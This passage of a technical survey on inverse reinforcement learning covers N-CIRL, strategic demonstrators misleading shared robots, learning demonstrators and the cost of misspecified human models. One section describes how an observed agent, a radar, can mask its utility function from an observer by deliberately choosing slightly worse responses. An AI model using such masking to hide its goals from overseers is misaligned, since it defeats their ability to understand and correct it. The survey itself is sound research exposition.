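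The result shows that outdated records are harmful, but not that interaction is always better than records. In the thief's game with γ = 1, a guard who trusts the record concedes 2/3 if it is correct and 4/3 if it is wrong, while the N-CIRL guard concedes 7/8 in both cases. Trusting the record is therefore better if it is right more than about 69% of the time, but the simulations did not vary how often it was right. N-CIRL also depends on its prior, since a guard whose prior rules out the true intent does no better than one who trusts a wrong record.

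The networks were also small. One ten-node graph already had 64 states and 676 actions for each player.

### Making a utility harder to reconstruct

Two papers from 2022 consider the problem from the observed agent's point of view. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) consider a radar whose target tries to infer the radar's utility function in order to jam it. The target changes its movements and observes how the radar reallocates its resources. An economist could study a shopper the same way, by changing prices and recording what the shopper buys with one dollar. Afriat's theorem gives the observer all the utility functions consistent with the choices.

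The radar's true utility is in that set, and its *margin* measures how far that utility is from failing the observer's test. The radar can mask its utility by deliberately choosing slightly worse responses, which reduces the margin. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes the amount of masking with a number η. At η = 0 the radar behaves as usual, and at η = 1 its true utility only just passes the test. For any η, the radar looks for the responses that achieve the required reduction with the smallest loss of performance.

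In simulations with 50 probes, small losses were enough for substantial masking. The loss depended heavily on the utility function. For the same η, one function required changes about ten times smaller than another. When the observer's measurements are noisy, the most extreme form of masking is for the radar to give the same response to every probe, which hides how it makes trade-offs but sacrifices the most performance.

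In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) study an agent that hides its budget from an observer who already controls its utility. The agent does this by deliberately overspending a little. In a simulated radar, hiding the budget more effectively required more overspending.

Reducing the margin leaves the true utility in the observer's set. Masking works against an observer who trusts the best-fitting utilities and does not suspect masking. An observer who expected it could look more closely at utilities that barely fit. Both papers leave that case to future work. It would turn the problem into a game in which each side anticipates the other, as in N-CIRL.

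### Several people teaching one robot

People who share a robot may want to mislead it even though they are not opponents. In a hypothetical example, one housemate prefers 18 degrees and the other prefers 22. A robot watches each of them set the thermostat for a day, then sets it to the average of the two temperatures, which minimises their total squared discomfort. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But the first housemate can get 18 by demonstrating 14, because the average of 14 and 22 is 18.

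In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study such situations and show that maximum-entropy IRL has the same weakness. In their experiment, two simulated people each demonstrate one path on a 5 × 6 grid with three features. The robot pools the paths, infers a single reward and acts on it. Since maximum-entropy IRL matches the average feature totals of the demonstrations, one person can try to pull that average towards their own ideal by aiming for twice the ideal minus the other person's totals. For example, if the ideal total for a feature is 18 and the other person's total is 22, the target is 14. The simulated person balances this target against the reward earned along the path.

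The manipulating person had feature weights of (0.9, 1, 0). That person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but by taking a misleading path when the other person's weights were (0, 0, 1). This shows that people can have an incentive to mislead when they disagree enough, but two pairs of simulated people aren't enough to tell how often this would happen in practice.

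In general, Fickinger and colleagues give each person the payoff

α × (reward while demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (reward from the robot's actions)

When α is close to zero, people care only about how the robot responds, so a demonstration works like a vote. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if every voter always has a best vote under a deterministic voting rule, whatever the others do, then the rule either lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same is true of robots that learn from demonstrations when α is small enough. Random choice helps little, because a robot that drew lots to decide whose demonstration to follow would give people no reason to mislead it but would ignore everyone except the person chosen.

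The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences, but here each person has one ideal temperature and likes settings less the further they are from it. If a third housemate wants 21 degrees and the robot uses the median, it chooses 21, and the first housemate cannot lower this by demonstrating 14 instead of 18.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a median in a similar way when people teach a system by comparing pairs of outcomes. They show that a single strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that any method that fully removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best total welfare for k people. Their median method removes most of that incentive and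 approaches the best policy as the number of people and the amount of data grow. It requires restrictions on the available policies, and each person's comparisons must cover those policies well.

### What a misleading demonstration costs

Unlike a voter, a demonstrator has to experience what they demonstrate, so the first housemate has to spend a day at 14 degrees to demonstrate that temperature. If discomfort is the squared distance from the ideal temperature and the other housemate is honest, the first housemate's best demonstration is 18 − 4(1 − α)/(1 + 3α). This is 14 degrees at α = 0, 17.2 at α = 0.5 and 17.9 at α = 0.9.

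If both housemates exaggerate at α = 0.5, they demonstrate 17 and 23. The robot still chooses 20, so both have a less comfortable day and neither gains anything from it.

When there are only a few separate options, the incentive to exaggerate can disappear. Suppose each person chooses an option T times while the robot watches, and the robot then acts once, treating each person's most frequent choice as a vote. If someone's best option is worth 0.5 and the next best 0.4, they lose at least 0.1 with each misleading choice. To change their vote, they must mislead at least half the time, so they lose at least 0.05T in total, while the robot's one action can gain them at most 0.5. Misleading the robot therefore never benefits them once T is above 10. Fickinger and colleagues' theorem formalises this argument.

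The robot in this result acts only once, whereas most assistants act far more often than people demonstrate. By the same argument, a robot that acts 1,000 times would need more than 10,000 demonstrations from each person. With three people, three options and equal numbers of demonstrations and robot actions, Fickinger and colleagues found that having people demonstrate their choices rather than announce them had a modest benefit, preventing manipulation in one ninth of the possible sets of preferences.

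Honest demonstrations may also leave out what the robot needs to know. Suppose one person values option X at 0.6 and Z at 0.4, and another values Y at 0.6 and Z at 0.4. The best compromise is Z, with a total value of 0.8, but each person always demonstrates their favourite, so the robot never sees anyone choose Z. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out each choice only the first time a person makes it, which encourages people to reveal their second and third choices too.

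### What the demonstrator knows about the learner

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any relation between the two players' rewards. In one example, a car and a pedestrian have different destinations but both want to avoid a collision. The car interacts with the pedestrian, finds the reward that makes the pedestrian's behaviour most probable, adjusts its own behaviour and repeats the process. The method assumes that the pedestrian acts on their true reward and does not try to influence what the car infers. If a pedestrian steps out confidently to make cars stop, the car may infer that this person cares little about safety.

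The models in this section make very different assumptions about what the demonstrator knows, and their errors differ accordingly:

| Model | What the demonstrator knows about the learner | What happens if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| N-CIRL | Its prior, and that it will adapt to what it sees | The defender is still protected but may be too cautious. A thief who never hides earns 7/8, when a guard who took the first night at face value would concede only 5/6 |
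| Masking a utility | Its inference algorithm, and that it does not suspect masking | The agent gives up performance and may still be found out |
| Exaggerating to a shared robot | How it combines demonstrations, and what the other people will demonstrate | The exaggeration can backfire. If the second housemate also demonstrates 18 degrees, a demonstration of 14 produces a setting of 16 |
| Interactive IRL with any rewards | How it behaves, but not how to exploit its inferences | The learner mistakes a bluff for a preference |

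## Inferring the goal of a demonstrator who is still learning

A thief who visits a second-choice site to mislead a guard knows what they want, but a newcomer trying out a town's cafés may go to the wrong one because they don't yet know which they like. An inverse reinforcement learning method that assumes the newcomer is an expert will treat those early visits as evidence of their preferences.

### Early mistakes look like preferences

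Suppose a newcomer visits cafés A, B and C twice each in the first six days, then goes to C every day. A learner assumes that the newcomer has always known the cafés and chooses with Boltzmann noise at β = 1. It infers how much more the newcomer values C than A from the logarithm of the ratio of C visits to A visits.

| Days recorded | Visits to A, B and C | Inferred lead of C over A |
|---|---|---|
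| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 8 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 102 | 2, 2, 98 | log 49 ≈ 3.89 |

The newcomer's tastes are the same in every row, so the inferred preference depends only on when the recording stops. The learner also ranks A and B equally, although one may be nearly as good as C and the other awful. Discarding the first six days would not fix this, because the remaining record shows only that C is best.

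### What a record of improvement reveals

When Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, he asked whether an observer could infer an agent's reward function while the agent was still learning, and not only afterwards. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) answered this for the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. Each action gives a random reward, and the demonstrator has to discover its average. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards.

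An observer can estimate how bad an option is from when the demonstrator gives up on it. One standard strategy, successive elimination, tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward trails the leader's by at least 2√(2 log T / n), where T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of times the demonstrator has tried each option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and T is 1,000, an observer that knows this rule can infer that an option dropped after 100 tries is about 0.74 worse than the best one, and an option dropped after 400 tries about 0.37 worse.

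Guo and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) for an option that the demonstrator tries n times on average, when n is at least 1. Their estimators come close to this limit, but the limit falls slowly as the demonstration gets longer, because good demonstrators explore little. The most efficient strategies try each inferior option a number of times proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds. Halving the limit for such an option therefore requires quadrupling log T, for example by going from 100 rounds to 100 million.

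Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example in which a demonstrator reveals their preference only if they are still learning. Button A should deliver an apple and button B a banana, but the machine swaps the fruit with probability ε. At ε = 0.5 the buttons make no difference, so a demonstrator who knows the machine presses them at random. A demonstrator who is still learning may press A, get an apple and take this one result at face value. Suppose they do, with β = 1, and that their preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1. They will press A again with probability 0.73 if they prefer apples and 0.27 if they prefer bananas. Seeing a second press of A therefore raises an observer's belief that they prefer apples from 0.5 to 0.73.

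Giles and Chan also tested four rewards that differ only by shaping, which a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator in a single environment cannot distinguish. After 500 trajectories from a learning demonstrator with β = 5, the learner assigned almost all probability to the right one. The simulated demonstrators started by valuing every action at zero. If shaping raises the value of every action in a state by 10, the first action tried there will look much better than the untried ones, and the demonstrator will tend to repeat it. The learner can use this tendency to identify the reward only because it has the demonstrator's starting estimates. A demonstrator who began with estimates of 10 would not show the tendency.

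### What a learner can infer without knowing the learning rule

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* sets out a framework with weaker assumptions. A demonstrator acts T times, and the learner predicts the reward function in each round from the actions so far. The paper considers two kinds of demonstrator. In the single-state case, their definitions are:

- A *no-regret* demonstrator earns at most f(T) less in total than it would have earned by always taking the best action, where f(T)/T shrinks to zero. With f(T) = √T, for example, it loses at most 100 points over 10,000 rounds.
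- A *Boltzmann learning* demonstrator makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on R̂ₜ, its estimate of the rewards in round t. The largest error in R̂ₜ, added up over all rounds, grows more slowly than T.

In a problem with several states, the no-regret condition compares the demonstrator with the best policy followed from the start, and the Boltzmann condition applies to the estimated action values in each state.

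These two models hardly overlap. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a fixed β keeps choosing inferior actions at a steady rate even after it has learned the rewards perfectly, so its total loss grows in proportion to T unless all actions are equally good.

The paper measures the learner's success in three ways, each added up over the rounds:

- The *best-response distance* is the reward lost by taking the action that the learner's prediction ranks first.
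- The *KL divergence* measures how far the Boltzmann choice probabilities under the predicted reward are from those under the true one.
- The *norm-based error* is, in its main version, the largest error in the predicted reward of any action.

The learner succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T, because its average error then goes to zero.

| Demonstrator | Best action | Choice probabilities | Size of rewards |
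|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Boltzmann learning | Listed as open | Listed as open | Proved possible |

The learner finds the best action by copying a no-regret demonstrator. In each round, it predicts a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's previous action and 0 for the rest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its first guess loses at most 1. After that, it repeats the demonstrator's losses one round late, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) bounds the demonstrator's total loss. With several states, the learner copies the demonstrator's last action in each state, and the bound becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

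The cafés show why the learner can't recover the size of the rewards. Suppose the newcomer's true reward is one of these:

| Café | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

A newcomer who happens to start at C and stays there has no regret under either reward and behaves identically under both. Whatever the learner predicts for A, it will be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases, in every round. If C closes, the learner can't say where the newcomer should go. (The paper's proof uses a simpler pair, in which either all actions have equal rewards or only the first has any.)

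This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, who assume a known strategy that responds to the gaps between rewards. They themselves give an example of a low-regret strategy that reveals nothing about those gaps. The demonstrator tries options at random for a fixed period, then commits to the one with the best average reward. It explores the same way whether the other options are slightly or much worse.

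A Boltzmann learning demonstrator never stops trying the inferior cafés. With β = 2 and accurate estimates, the newcomer visits A, B and C with probabilities 0.42, 0.07 and 0.51 under the first reward, and the probabilities for A and B swap under the second. The paper's method counts how often the demonstrator has taken each action, takes the logarithms of the counts and divides by β. This gives the differences between the rewards, and their known total then determines each one. The method relies on early mistakes becoming a small part of a long record, because it doesn't model how the demonstrator learns.

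The learner has to know β, and the guarantee holds only after the demonstrator has tried every action. The error bound grows as the rarest action gets rarer. At β = 10, the newcomer would visit the worst café about once in 30,000 choices, so here too a more careful demonstrator is harder to learn from.

This result partly settles the two cases that the paper lists as open. In the single-state case, if every predicted reward is within e of the true one, acting on the prediction loses at most 2e, so accurate rewards also give good actions. Similar reasoning covers the choice probabilities, but the paper's conjectured KL bound of order β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions, remains open there. That bound would not get worse when some actions are rare.

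### Recovering what the demonstrator believes

The newcomer may have had one bad meal at the best café and never gone back. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover the demonstrator's current beliefs about the options instead of the true rewards. They argue that the actions can reveal only those beliefs without further information.

The method covers strategies that resemble Thompson sampling, in which a demonstrator chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far. In the main model, the probability of choosing option a is v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ), where μₐ is the believed average reward, σₐ is the demonstrator's uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The learner can calculate σₐ from the number of times the demonstrator has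 tried option a, if it knows the demonstrator's initial uncertainty and how variable the rewards are. It can then invert v to find μₐ − κ for each option, and subtract these values to get the difference between two options' believed average rewards without knowing κ.

Suppose v is the normal distribution function and the newcomer chooses C with probability 0.84 and A with probability 0.16. These probabilities correspond to about +1 and −1 standard deviations. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for C and 0.2 for A, the newcomer believes that C is better by 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3.

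The inversion becomes unstable once the demonstrator settles on one option. The inferred gap is 0.93 if the probability of choosing C is 0.999, and 1.12 if it is 0.9999, but telling these probabilities apart would take thousands of choices. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the demonstrator departs from its usual option and both options have a reasonable probability. They assume that the learner can estimate these probabilities while the demonstrator's beliefs are changing. This is hard to do from a single sequence, which has only one choice per round.

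### Demonstrators that follow a known update rule

For tasks with many states, two methods assume that the demonstrator improves by *policy gradient*, adjusting the numbers in its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each change in the policy gives linear equations for the weights.

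Their motivating example is a driver learning a new circuit. Suppose the driver's policy is a single number for how late to brake, and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, is 0.1. At first, raising the number by one unit would gain 2 units of speed and lose 1 of safety, and the driver raises it by 0.5. If w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on safety, then

0.1 × (2w₁ − w₂) = 0.5

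Later, another unit would add 1 to speed and take 3 from safety. The driver makes no further change, so w₁ = 3w₂, and the weights are 3 and 1. The finished policy alone would have given only their ratio. A learner that doesn't know the learning rate also recovers only the ratio, because doubling the weights and halving the rate produces the same changes.

When the observer sees only trajectories, Ramponi and colleagues first clone the demonstrator's policy at each stage, then alternate between estimating its learning rates and its reward weights until both settle. They proved that with enough trajectories from each stage, a single policy improvement can be enough to recover the weights. In a gridworld with five kinds of terrain, their method recovered the weights from four types of simulated demonstrator, including some that did not use policy gradients. The earlier method of Jacq and colleagues,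 which assumes that each policy improves on the last, failed on the policy-gradient demonstrator. It also failed on a simulated hopping robot, where the new method found a good reward. However, the new method had an advantage in the hopping test because it was given suitable reward features, while the earlier method had to train a neural network.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) represent the reward with a neural network instead of assuming known features. They use only trajectories, but they assume that the learning rate is known and small, that the demonstrator uses a particular policy-gradient algorithm, and that the observer sees every state and action. One episode contains too few actions to clone a policy, so they pool 15 consecutive episodes and treat them as if one policy had produced them. Pooling more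 episodes gives more data but mixes policies that differ more.

The demonstrator learned to cross a 7 × 7 grid over 5,000 episodes. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Cloning with a network of a different size from the demonstrator's sometimes made no difference, but one twice as wide reduced the score to 46.9. The new policies ran in the same grid, so the test doesn't show whether the reward transfers.

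Sivakumar and colleagues also give an error bound for the cloned policies, but it is of little use for this experiment. With their discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15, the bound is informative only if the policy's action probabilities change by less than about 0.00002 per episode. At that rate, they could change by at most 0.09 in 5,000 episodes, which is far too little to learn the task.

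### How accurate the model of learning has to be

Giles and Chan measured the effect of a wrong assumption in a 5 × 5 gridworld with 25 possible rewards, so the learner's prior probability for the true reward was 4%. When the learner assumed that a demonstrator who was still learning had a fixed policy, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. Assuming that a fixed demonstrator was still learning was about as harmful. Trajectories became more informative as the demonstrator approached its final policy, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. But rehearsal hides the exploration that Guo and colleagues learn from.

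A rough model of the demonstrator's learning was often enough to infer the reward. In the simulated demonstrators, a parameter λ set how much they judged an action by the rewards that followed it rather than by their current estimates of future reward. For a demonstrator with λ = 0.5, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% when it assumed any λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches did as badly as ignoring the demonstrator's learning.

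With the right model, the learning demonstrator was more informative than the fixed one at β = 2 but less informative at β = 10. In small random environments, each trajectory from a learning demonstrator revealed less than one from a fixed demonstrator, but all its trajectories together revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that a fixed demonstrator answers the same question again and again, while a learning one reacts to many different experiences. All their demonstrators were simulated, and it is unclear whether people learn the same way.

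### Helping someone who is still finding out

CIRL assumes that the human knows the reward. Even in the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, where preferences change, the human knows the current ones. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who discovers the reward while a robot is helping. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, based on the options and rewards so far.
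2. The robot takes that option or a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot took and what reward it gave. The robot never sees the reward.

If the person already knows the best option and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can take the most frequent suggestion, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. With a person who is still learning, this rule can fail permanently. Suppose a familiar café is worth 0.5 and a new one is worth 0.8 on average, but the first few visits to the new one go badly. If the person then suggests the familiar café every time and the robot follows, they never return to the new one and lose an average of 0.3 per visit. A better robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often. Chan and colleagues proved that such a robot's average loss shrinks to zero if the person suggests the option with the best average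 to date more often than any other.

People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. "Win-stay, lose-shift" means repeating an option after a success and switching at random after a failure. It is a poor strategy because it abandons even a good option after every failure. But when rewards are only 0 or 1, the robot can work out the last reward from each of the person's suggestions and so follow the best possible strategy. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot helping a person who used win-stay, lose-shift lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without help. Across 12 human strategies, those whose early choices carried more information about the best option lost less when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

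Chan and colleagues then tested robots trained on the wrong model of the person. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total reward over 50 rounds. An "epsilon-greedy" person usually picks the option with the best average so far but occasionally chooses at random. A "noisy expert" knows the rewards from the start but sometimes chooses at random.

| Person's actual strategy | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes noisy expert |
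|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (average plus a bonus for uncertainty) | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed the person was a noisy expert, four of the five learners did worse than with no help. The losses with the Gittins strategy in the first column come from imperfect training, since a robot could always do exactly what the person suggests. The epsilon-greedy assumption helped all four of the weaker learners, but other wrong models of learning often did harm. For example, a robot that expected win-stay, lose-shift reduced an epsilon-greedy person's reward by 0.60. These results are less encouraging than the result for λ, probably because the strategies differ in kind and not just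 in one parameter.

In another version, the robot either chooses an option itself or lets the person choose. Robots trained with learning people first tried all the options so that the person could experience them, then watched what the person chose, and then took that option. Robots trained with noisy experts skipped the first stage, because an expert doesn't need to be shown the options.

Lawrence Chan later reassessed the work and still agreed with its main idea, that a robot can fail permanently if it ignores the fact that a person is still learning. But Chan thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting and that a test with real people would have been more valuable than some of the theorems. An earlier draft covered general environments, and restricting it to bandits removed much of what made the problem interesting. The paper also gives no practical way to model how a particular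 person learns, because its robots trained against simulated people whose strategies the researchers chose. In Chan's view, almost nobody in AI safety has built on the paper, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models.

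## Measuring the cost of a wrong model of the demonstrator

A robot can do worse than no robot at all if it mistakes a novice for a noisy expert, mistakes work for teaching, or overrules corrections because its prior is wrong. These are all cases of misspecification, in which the assumed relation between a demonstrator's reward and its behaviour differs from the true one. Whether an IRL method uses a discriminator, an equilibrium or a cooperative game, it looks for a reward under which its model of the demonstrator reproduces the observed behaviour. If that model is wrong, the inferred reward shifts to compensate for the error.

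### Behaviour cannot separate goals from irrationality

One way to avoid assuming a wrong model might be to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot determine both. They split a demonstrator into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Any reward can then explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Here are four explanations of the robot that goes right to its dock in the corridor:

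| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 10 for docking | Picks the policy with the highest total reward |
| −10 for docking | Picks the policy with the lowest total reward |
| 0 everywhere | Goes right whatever the reward is |
| 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

All four explanations predict the robot's moves exactly. But a helper that accepted the first would carry the robot to the dock, and one that accepted the second would carry it away. Watching the robot in other environments can expose a shaped reward, but it can't distinguish between the first two explanations. If a technician swaps the wires, both predict that the robot will switch to issuing "left".

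Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and reward. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. The third and fourth are among the simplest possible, because a short program can build them directly from the observed policy.

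A realistic model of a person is probably a much longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full model would have to include the size of this effect for each product. This part of the argument is not a proof, and comparing program lengths also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

People constantly judge each other's goals and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It requires that β not be negative, which rules out a demonstrator who prefers worse outcomes.

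### A wrong β

Suppose someone chooses tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. Under the Boltzmann model, tea is worth log(0.7 / 0.3) / β more than coffee, which is 0.85 at β = 1 and 0.42 at β = 2. Tea ranks first in both cases. If the person's true β is the same for every choice, and the learner uses the same wrong β for all of them, every inferred difference is wrong by the same factor, so the inferred trade-offs are still correct.

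A learner that assumes a single β may make the wrong choice if the person chooses more carefully in some situations than in others. Suppose the same person picks the shorter of two queues 80% of the time. If their β is 1 for drinks and 2 for queues, the short queue is worth log(4) / 2 ≈ 0.69 to them. That is less than the 0.85 by which they value tea over coffee, so they would rather queue for tea than get coffee quickly. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both choices values the short queue at 1.39 and wrongly fetches coffee.

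### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which wrong models of the demonstrator still lead to an acceptable reward when the learner has unlimited data. Under the weaker of its two standards, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true reward in the environment where the learner observes the demonstrator, while the stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

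The learner in the drinks example meets the weaker standard because tea from the short queue is best under both rewards. It fails the stricter standard because it ranks coffee from the short queue above tea from the long queue.

| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
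| Boltzmann | If the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | For some errors, which have no simple description | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the most tolerant of the three, but it still fails when the demonstrator has a strong systematic bias. If a dieter who passes a bakery every day goes in more often than not, the learner will infer that going in is best.

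None of the three models is guaranteed to meet even the weaker standard if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition rule. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 prefers room A to room B by 1 point. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 could explain this with a reward that subtracts 909 points on entering room A and adds 1,000 a step later, since 0.91 × 1,000 − 909 = 1. With the true discount factor, the same reward makes room A 9 points worse than room B.

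This analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it doesn't distinguish slight errors from disastrous ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) repeats it with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A wrong β is still harmless, but an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition rule can lead to an error of about 0.5 in the inferred reward for some true rewards.

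They also studied models that predict slightly wrong choice probabilities. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small errors in these probabilities can push the STARC distance close to 1. For example, a person with β = 1 who values tea 0.01 more than coffee behaves almost exactly like one with the opposite preference, but their rewards are opposites under the STARC distance because it does not depend on the overall size of the rewards.

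These are worst cases. Reversing a preference worth 0.01 does the person little harm, at least in the same environment. A learner could infer the strange reward for room A only if its reward model allowed such large offsetting terms. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might remove some bad cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Their theorems show that no guarantee covers every reward, but they don't show how large the errors usually are.

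### How large the errors were in tests

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question with theory and experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first proved that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, they can construct, for any dataset and any assumed model, a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator favours tiny ranges around the actions in the dataset. The ranges are too narrow to change the overall behaviour much, but the learner sees no actions outside them. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because they had to design its behaviour around the data.

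Their positive result requires the true and assumed policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, once increasing a parameter starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve. A more accurate model of the demonstrator therefore gives a tighter bound on the reward error.

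Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. In a 3 × 3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up from the centre is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause, but these bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ = 0.98, the bound for a total error of 0.01 in a demonstrator's beliefs about the next state is 750, which is too large to be informative. The experiments therefore provide better evidence.

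In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from simulated demonstrators who could also stop at a safer waypoint. Some demonstrators slipped 30% of the time but expected to slip less often, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training. In all these tests, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

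Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated this clone as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of models of the human that mixed the clone with a near-optimal pilot. As the clone's share rose, the error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps.

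These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, so the learner could not make offsetting errors like those in the room example. The models in the human test also improved by moving straight towards the correct one, whereas a real modeller might fix one bias and leave another, or introduce a new one.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters, because a tiny reward is close to its negative, which implies the opposite preferences, and a large reward is far from its double, which implies the same ones. They also object to assuming that the data identify a single reward. Both objections matter less in these tests, where the unknown number was the value of a goal or the position of a pad, than they would for a reward with many free parameters.

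### Options the demonstrator never considered

A model can also be wrong about what else the demonstrator could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

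They tested such errors in four gridworlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of options, and the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. In the table, regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true set, and each row averages 24 cases. "Best path" means the best in either set.

| Robot's error about the options | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret |
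|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one error into the other, while the person chooses the same path in both cases. The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's assumed set. If the person picks the less bad of two long paths through lava, and the robot assumes that shorter paths with less lava were available, the robot infers that the person likes lava and long paths. The median regret was zero in every row, so a few such reversals, with regrets of up to 24.7, explain the high average.

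Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because this makes the error in the last row less likely. But in the peanut example the assumed set is already too large (the fourth row), so asking the shopper which packets they noticed would be safer. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the robot can at least tell that its model is wrong and act cautiously.

### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

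If the learner already knows what a demonstrator wants in some tasks, it can use their behaviour there to learn how they plan. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning in 7,000 small gridworlds with known rewards. They then froze the network and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in 1,000 other gridworlds.

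A second version of the method needs no known rewards. It starts with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Both versions assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task, and the second also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

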